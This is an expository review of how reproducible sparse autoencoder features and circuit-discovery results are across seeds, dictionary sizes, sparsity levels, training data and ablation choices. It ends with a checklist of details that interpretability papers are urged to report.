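PW-MCC is an average of similarities between partnered latents, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents reappeared. If 60% of latents have a partner with a similarity of 0.98 and the other 40% have one with 0.50, the average is about 0.79, even though that 40% have no close counterpart. The formula also ignores the sign of the similarity, so it counts two opposite directions as a perfect match. An SAE's latents can't take negative values, so opposite directions would represent different things.

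But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests that their SAEs agreed more than those of Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues' SAEs had half as many latents and were trained at a different place in the model. They also tried several settings for each kind of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. Their result shows how consistent an SAE can be when tuned for consistency, which Paulo and Belrose didn't do.

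The papers also report conflicting results about architecture. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with ReLU SAEs than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, and trace the low score of their ReLU SAEs partly to a large group of rarely active latents. PW-MCC averages over every latent, so these lower the score as much as any others. These results don't establish that either architecture is generally more consistent across seeds.

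Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. Under a theorem they use, two dictionaries are identical apart from the order and length of their directions if both reconstruct the data perfectly with exactly $k$ latents per input and no two sparse combinations of latents give the same output. The theorem requires a particular set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of latents. Their smallest artificial test, with 16 latents and $k = 3$, would need 940,800 examples, but they used 50,000. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly either, so the case for consistency depends on the experiments.

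### What the unstable latents are

With only two or three seeds, it is hard to say how likely a particular latent is to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and counted how often each latent had a match with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match about 75% of the time. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

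The stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents, which were more often described in terms of phrases. Removing stable latents worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

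Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents often reflect an arbitrary choice of axes within a region that every run finds. If a model represents some property as a point in a plane, one run might cover the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another might use the same directions turned by 60 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane with two active latents. But the highest similarity between directions from the two sets is 0.5, so the runs share no latents at a threshold of 0.7.

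The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The unstable latents span an effective 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two regions that each cover more than half of the space would overlap a good deal by chance. More convincingly, a classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked nearly as well on other runs. In artificial data, the SAEs also found the right region but not the individual features in it.

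Few groups can train 96 SAEs to find out which latents to trust. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run, using six simple statistics for each latent. In SAEs on Pythia-70M, their classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 82%, was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

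Their classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but its performance on GPT-2 depended on how the researchers standardised the six statistics. One of these varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. The classifier did worse than chance (41%) when they used Pythia's averages and spreads, and reached 77% when they used GPT-2's own. Anyone who reuses such a classifier or a published dictionary needs to know how to scale its inputs.

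Even with a shared training library, the latents in a dictionary depend on the random seed. Setting the seed lets someone repeat a run, and publishing the dictionary gives everyone the same latents, but neither removes this dependence. The libraries make it easy to measure, because a second run needs only a different seed. To reduce it, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained an SAE briefly, starting from those. The resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary one, explained almost as much variance and did about as well on SAEBench.

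### Larger dictionaries

Changing the number of latents changes the dictionary even more directly than changing the seed does. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's *canonical units*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines these as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The paper tests this idea on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and on two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

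Their method, *SAE stitching*, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. If we add a latent that contributes (0, 1), the error falls to 0, so the latent carries information the small SAE missed. If we instead add a latent that contributes (2, 0), the output becomes (4, 0) and the error rises to 5, because the small SAE already had that information.

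Leask and colleagues found many latents of both kinds. The first kind shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Some of the second kind are narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, a pattern earlier researchers had described as splitting. Others resemble several of the smaller SAE's latents, so the larger SAE seems to have combined them.

To study these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that represent scientists, Germany, famous people and other concepts. The parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. A larger dictionary therefore adds information, splits some latents and merges others. No size is correct for every purpose, and they recommend trying several.

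Splitting may have a geometric cause. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider features that need more than one dimension, such as the months of the year, which Mistral-7B arranges in a ring. If an SAE can use at most $k$ latents for a feature of strength $t$ with $d > k$ dimensions, the number of directions it needs to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to

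$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a two-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles the minimum number of directions. With two active latents, two directions are enough, but Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the L1 penalty still favours extra ones. They don't claim this for TopK. Their alternative learns small groups of directions and activates a whole group at a time, which reduced absorption in GPT-2 but worsened reconstruction.

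Shared collections let researchers repeat an analysis at several widths without training anything. If they use only the default width, they can't tell which of their latents depend on that width.

### The wrong L0

In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE learns incorrect features if its L0, the number of active latents per token, is incorrect.

For example, suppose a model has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 whenever it is present. A fifth of inputs contain both features, and the rest contain only one. With $k = 2$, a dictionary with the two true directions reconstructs every input exactly. With $k = 1$, the same dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 whenever both features are present, or 0.20 on average. Tilting each direction about 13 degrees towards the other reduces that average to 0.15. Training with $k = 1$ would therefore favour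 latents that mix the two features.

Too many active latents cause a different problem. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three values of $k$, on activations with 512 dimensions, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs:

| k | Latents active often enough to study | Stable latents, as a share of all latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
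| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Many latents were dead or nearly dead at $k = 256$, but this doesn't fully explain the instability, since only about 16% of the active ones were stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as $k$ rises. Reconstruction keeps improving, so it can't be used to detect the drop in overlap.

Song and colleagues recommend using PW-MCC to choose $k$, since very low and very high values of $k$ both lowered it in their artificial data. This is a reasonable check, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are right. In the example with $k = 1$, runs with different seeds could all learn the same tilted directions and score a perfect 1. Low agreement doesn't prove that the latents are wrong either. In one artificial test, SAEs with twice as many latents as there were features matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each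 other with only 0.77, because the extra latents differed between runs.

### How much text, and which text

An SAE can also look finished before its latents have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. At 25 million, reconstruction was already very close to the reference. The latents were not, as these results for Gemma 2 2B show:

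| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same latent in the reference, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. The same-partner test alone can be misleading, since one pair that passed it consisted of a latent for medical topics and a latent for mathematical expressions and code. The table isn't a fair comparison of BatchTopK with ReLU, because some of the paper's ReLU SAEs had around 1,000 active latents per token, while its BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160.

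Two details make the numbers hard to interpret. First, Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once. These statements seem to conflict, because at their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller runs were also shorter, some of the difference comes from fewer updates rather than less data. Second, in two of the three matched pairs that the paper shows, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. With different seeds, the shared percentages would probably be lower.

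Results also depend on how activations are selected. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples contained longer activations, by 29% on average for the smallest sample. They gave worse reconstruction but higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. A paper that reports only the number of tokens therefore omits a choice that can change which SAE looks better.

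The order of the text may also affect how well results repeat. Paulo and Belrose gave all seeds the same data in the same order, as did Lim and colleagues, who note that this probably makes latents easier to match. A group that shuffles the text differently for each seed should therefore expect less agreement than these papers report.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a universal list of its features. Leask and colleagues take a similar view. An SAE can be useful even if another SAE would divide the same activations differently.

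Song and colleagues reply that a stable decomposition is more useful because researchers could reuse descriptions from one SAE in the next, and outsiders would have more reason to trust latents trained on private data. They accept that exploring a single run can be worthwhile, but think claims about causes or safety require latents that reappear across runs.

How much stability matters depends on the claim. If a classifier built from latents works on new text, it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced different latents. Training with a second seed is an obvious test, though, of a claim that a model represents a concept with one particular direction. Instability most weakens claims that something is absent, because many interpretable latents appear in only some runs. Failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent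 deception.

### Circuit scores

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers believe carries out a task. They test its faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Miller and others showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to details of the ablation, such as what replaces the removed outputs and whether researchers remove whole components or single connections.

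Suppose the full model's logit for "John" is 4 higher than its logit for "Mary". Setting everything outside the circuit to its average over similar sentences gives a difference of 3.2, so the circuit scores 80%. Setting everything outside to zero might give a difference of 1.0, for a score of 25%. The averages keep what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name, but with zeros the circuit has to supply that information too. The two scores therefore measure performance on different tasks, as Miller and others also pointed out.

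The search for a circuit can also be unstable. EAP-IG, a popular method, uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, which is much faster than ablating connections one by one. Researchers then keep the connections with the highest scores. In 2025, Méloux and others repeated the search with new samples of prompts, paraphrased prompts, different settings and added noise, and the resulting circuits varied considerably. Some variation is likely when many connections have scores close to the cutoff, because a small change in the estimates can then change which ones are kept.

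Software can standardise the ablation, which makes scores comparable within one library, but researchers still have to choose an ablation that suits their claim. Once the code exists, repeating the search on resampled prompts takes little extra work and shows which connections depend on the sample.

### Reruns by other teams and by AI agents

Findings about seeds have been replicated to a modest extent, with trends holding up better than any single percentage. Earlier work had found that over 90% of latents in GPT-2 SAEs were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose got much lower figures, and point out that the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Lim and colleagues later studied another Pythia model and, like Paulo and Belrose, found that agreement generally rises with longer training and falls with larger $k$.

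Coding agents could make such reruns much less work. MechInterp-Replication, a project by Zach Goldfine that Lin and colleagues featured in April 2026, gives an agent a standard structure for repeating a paper's experiments on another model and submitting the results. It can run on a laptop. Goldfine used it for a draft replication of Anthropic's paper on emotion concepts, with six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

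For now, this draft is weak evidence about the original paper. Goldfine describes it as an initial attempt, made while he was learning the field through a course. Lin and colleagues were still hoping for comparisons with human replications and for notebooks that would let others rerun the results quickly. The models also differed from the original one. If a finding appears in a small Llama model, it is more general than the first paper showed, but if it doesn't appear, the cause could be the model, the agent's code or the original claim. An agent's reliability would be easier to judge if it also had to repeat some studies with known errors.

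### One tool's choices in many papers

Tool developers often say that their software makes research more reproducible. Dumas makes this claim for nnterp because code written for one model also runs on others. The claim is plausible, but the tests included with nnterp show only that the code runs, not that more findings can be replicated. Testing the claim would require comparing how often independent teams replicate studies with and without the shared tool. The notebooks that Barez and colleagues released with their survey let readers reproduce key findings, but rerunning the same code can't reveal an error in it.

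Shared definitions have a clearer benefit. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent, as do Ghosh and colleagues, so their percentages at least measure the same thing. Without such agreement, results are hard to combine. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in assumptions, goals and settings complicate any conclusion about how well SAEs work.

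But researchers can also copy a threshold that doesn't suit their case. Gerasimov and colleagues took their similarity threshold of 0.7 from Leask and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues took it from Gerasimov and colleagues. Leask and colleagues had used 0.7 only for GPT-2, and used 0.4 for Gemma Scope after looking at the data. The percentages in all of these papers could change with the threshold, so a curve over several thresholds would be more informative.

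A hidden default can even produce a finding. Balagansky and others matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and got encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the Gemma Scope team that all of its SAEs had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. A group that trained its own SAEs with a different seed for each layer might fail to repeat the result and not know why.

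Papers that use the same benchmark or library can share an error, and until someone notices it, their results seem to confirm one another. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions inherit the assumptions of SAEBench, which they used for both training and evaluation. They found that more data hardly changed scores on targeted probe perturbation and had no consistent effect on spurious correlation removal. Chanin's audit found that both tests track the recovery of known features poorly, so the flat results may reflect the tests rather than the SAEs. A Transformers update that changed what some layers return also affected many experiments at once, though a shared error is easier to fix than many separate ones.

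### What to report

For another group to repeat a result, a paper should report:

- the exact model and library versions, the hook point, and any weight processing or scaling;
- the seed of every run, how many runs there were, and whether they shared starting weights or data order;
- the type and width of the dictionary, the L0 measured after training, and the share of dead latents;
- the source of the text, the number of tokens and training steps, and how the activations were selected;
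- which settings the researchers tried, and which score they used to choose among them;
- for overlap between dictionaries, whether they compared encoders, decoders or both, how they matched latents, the threshold, and whether they counted dead latents;
- for circuits, what they ablated, what they replaced it with, how they calculated the score, and how much the circuit changed with new prompts;
- for each important latent, its direction and its activations on some public text, so that a group with a different dictionary can look for a counterpart;
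- the version of any benchmark, with the results of each run as well as the average.
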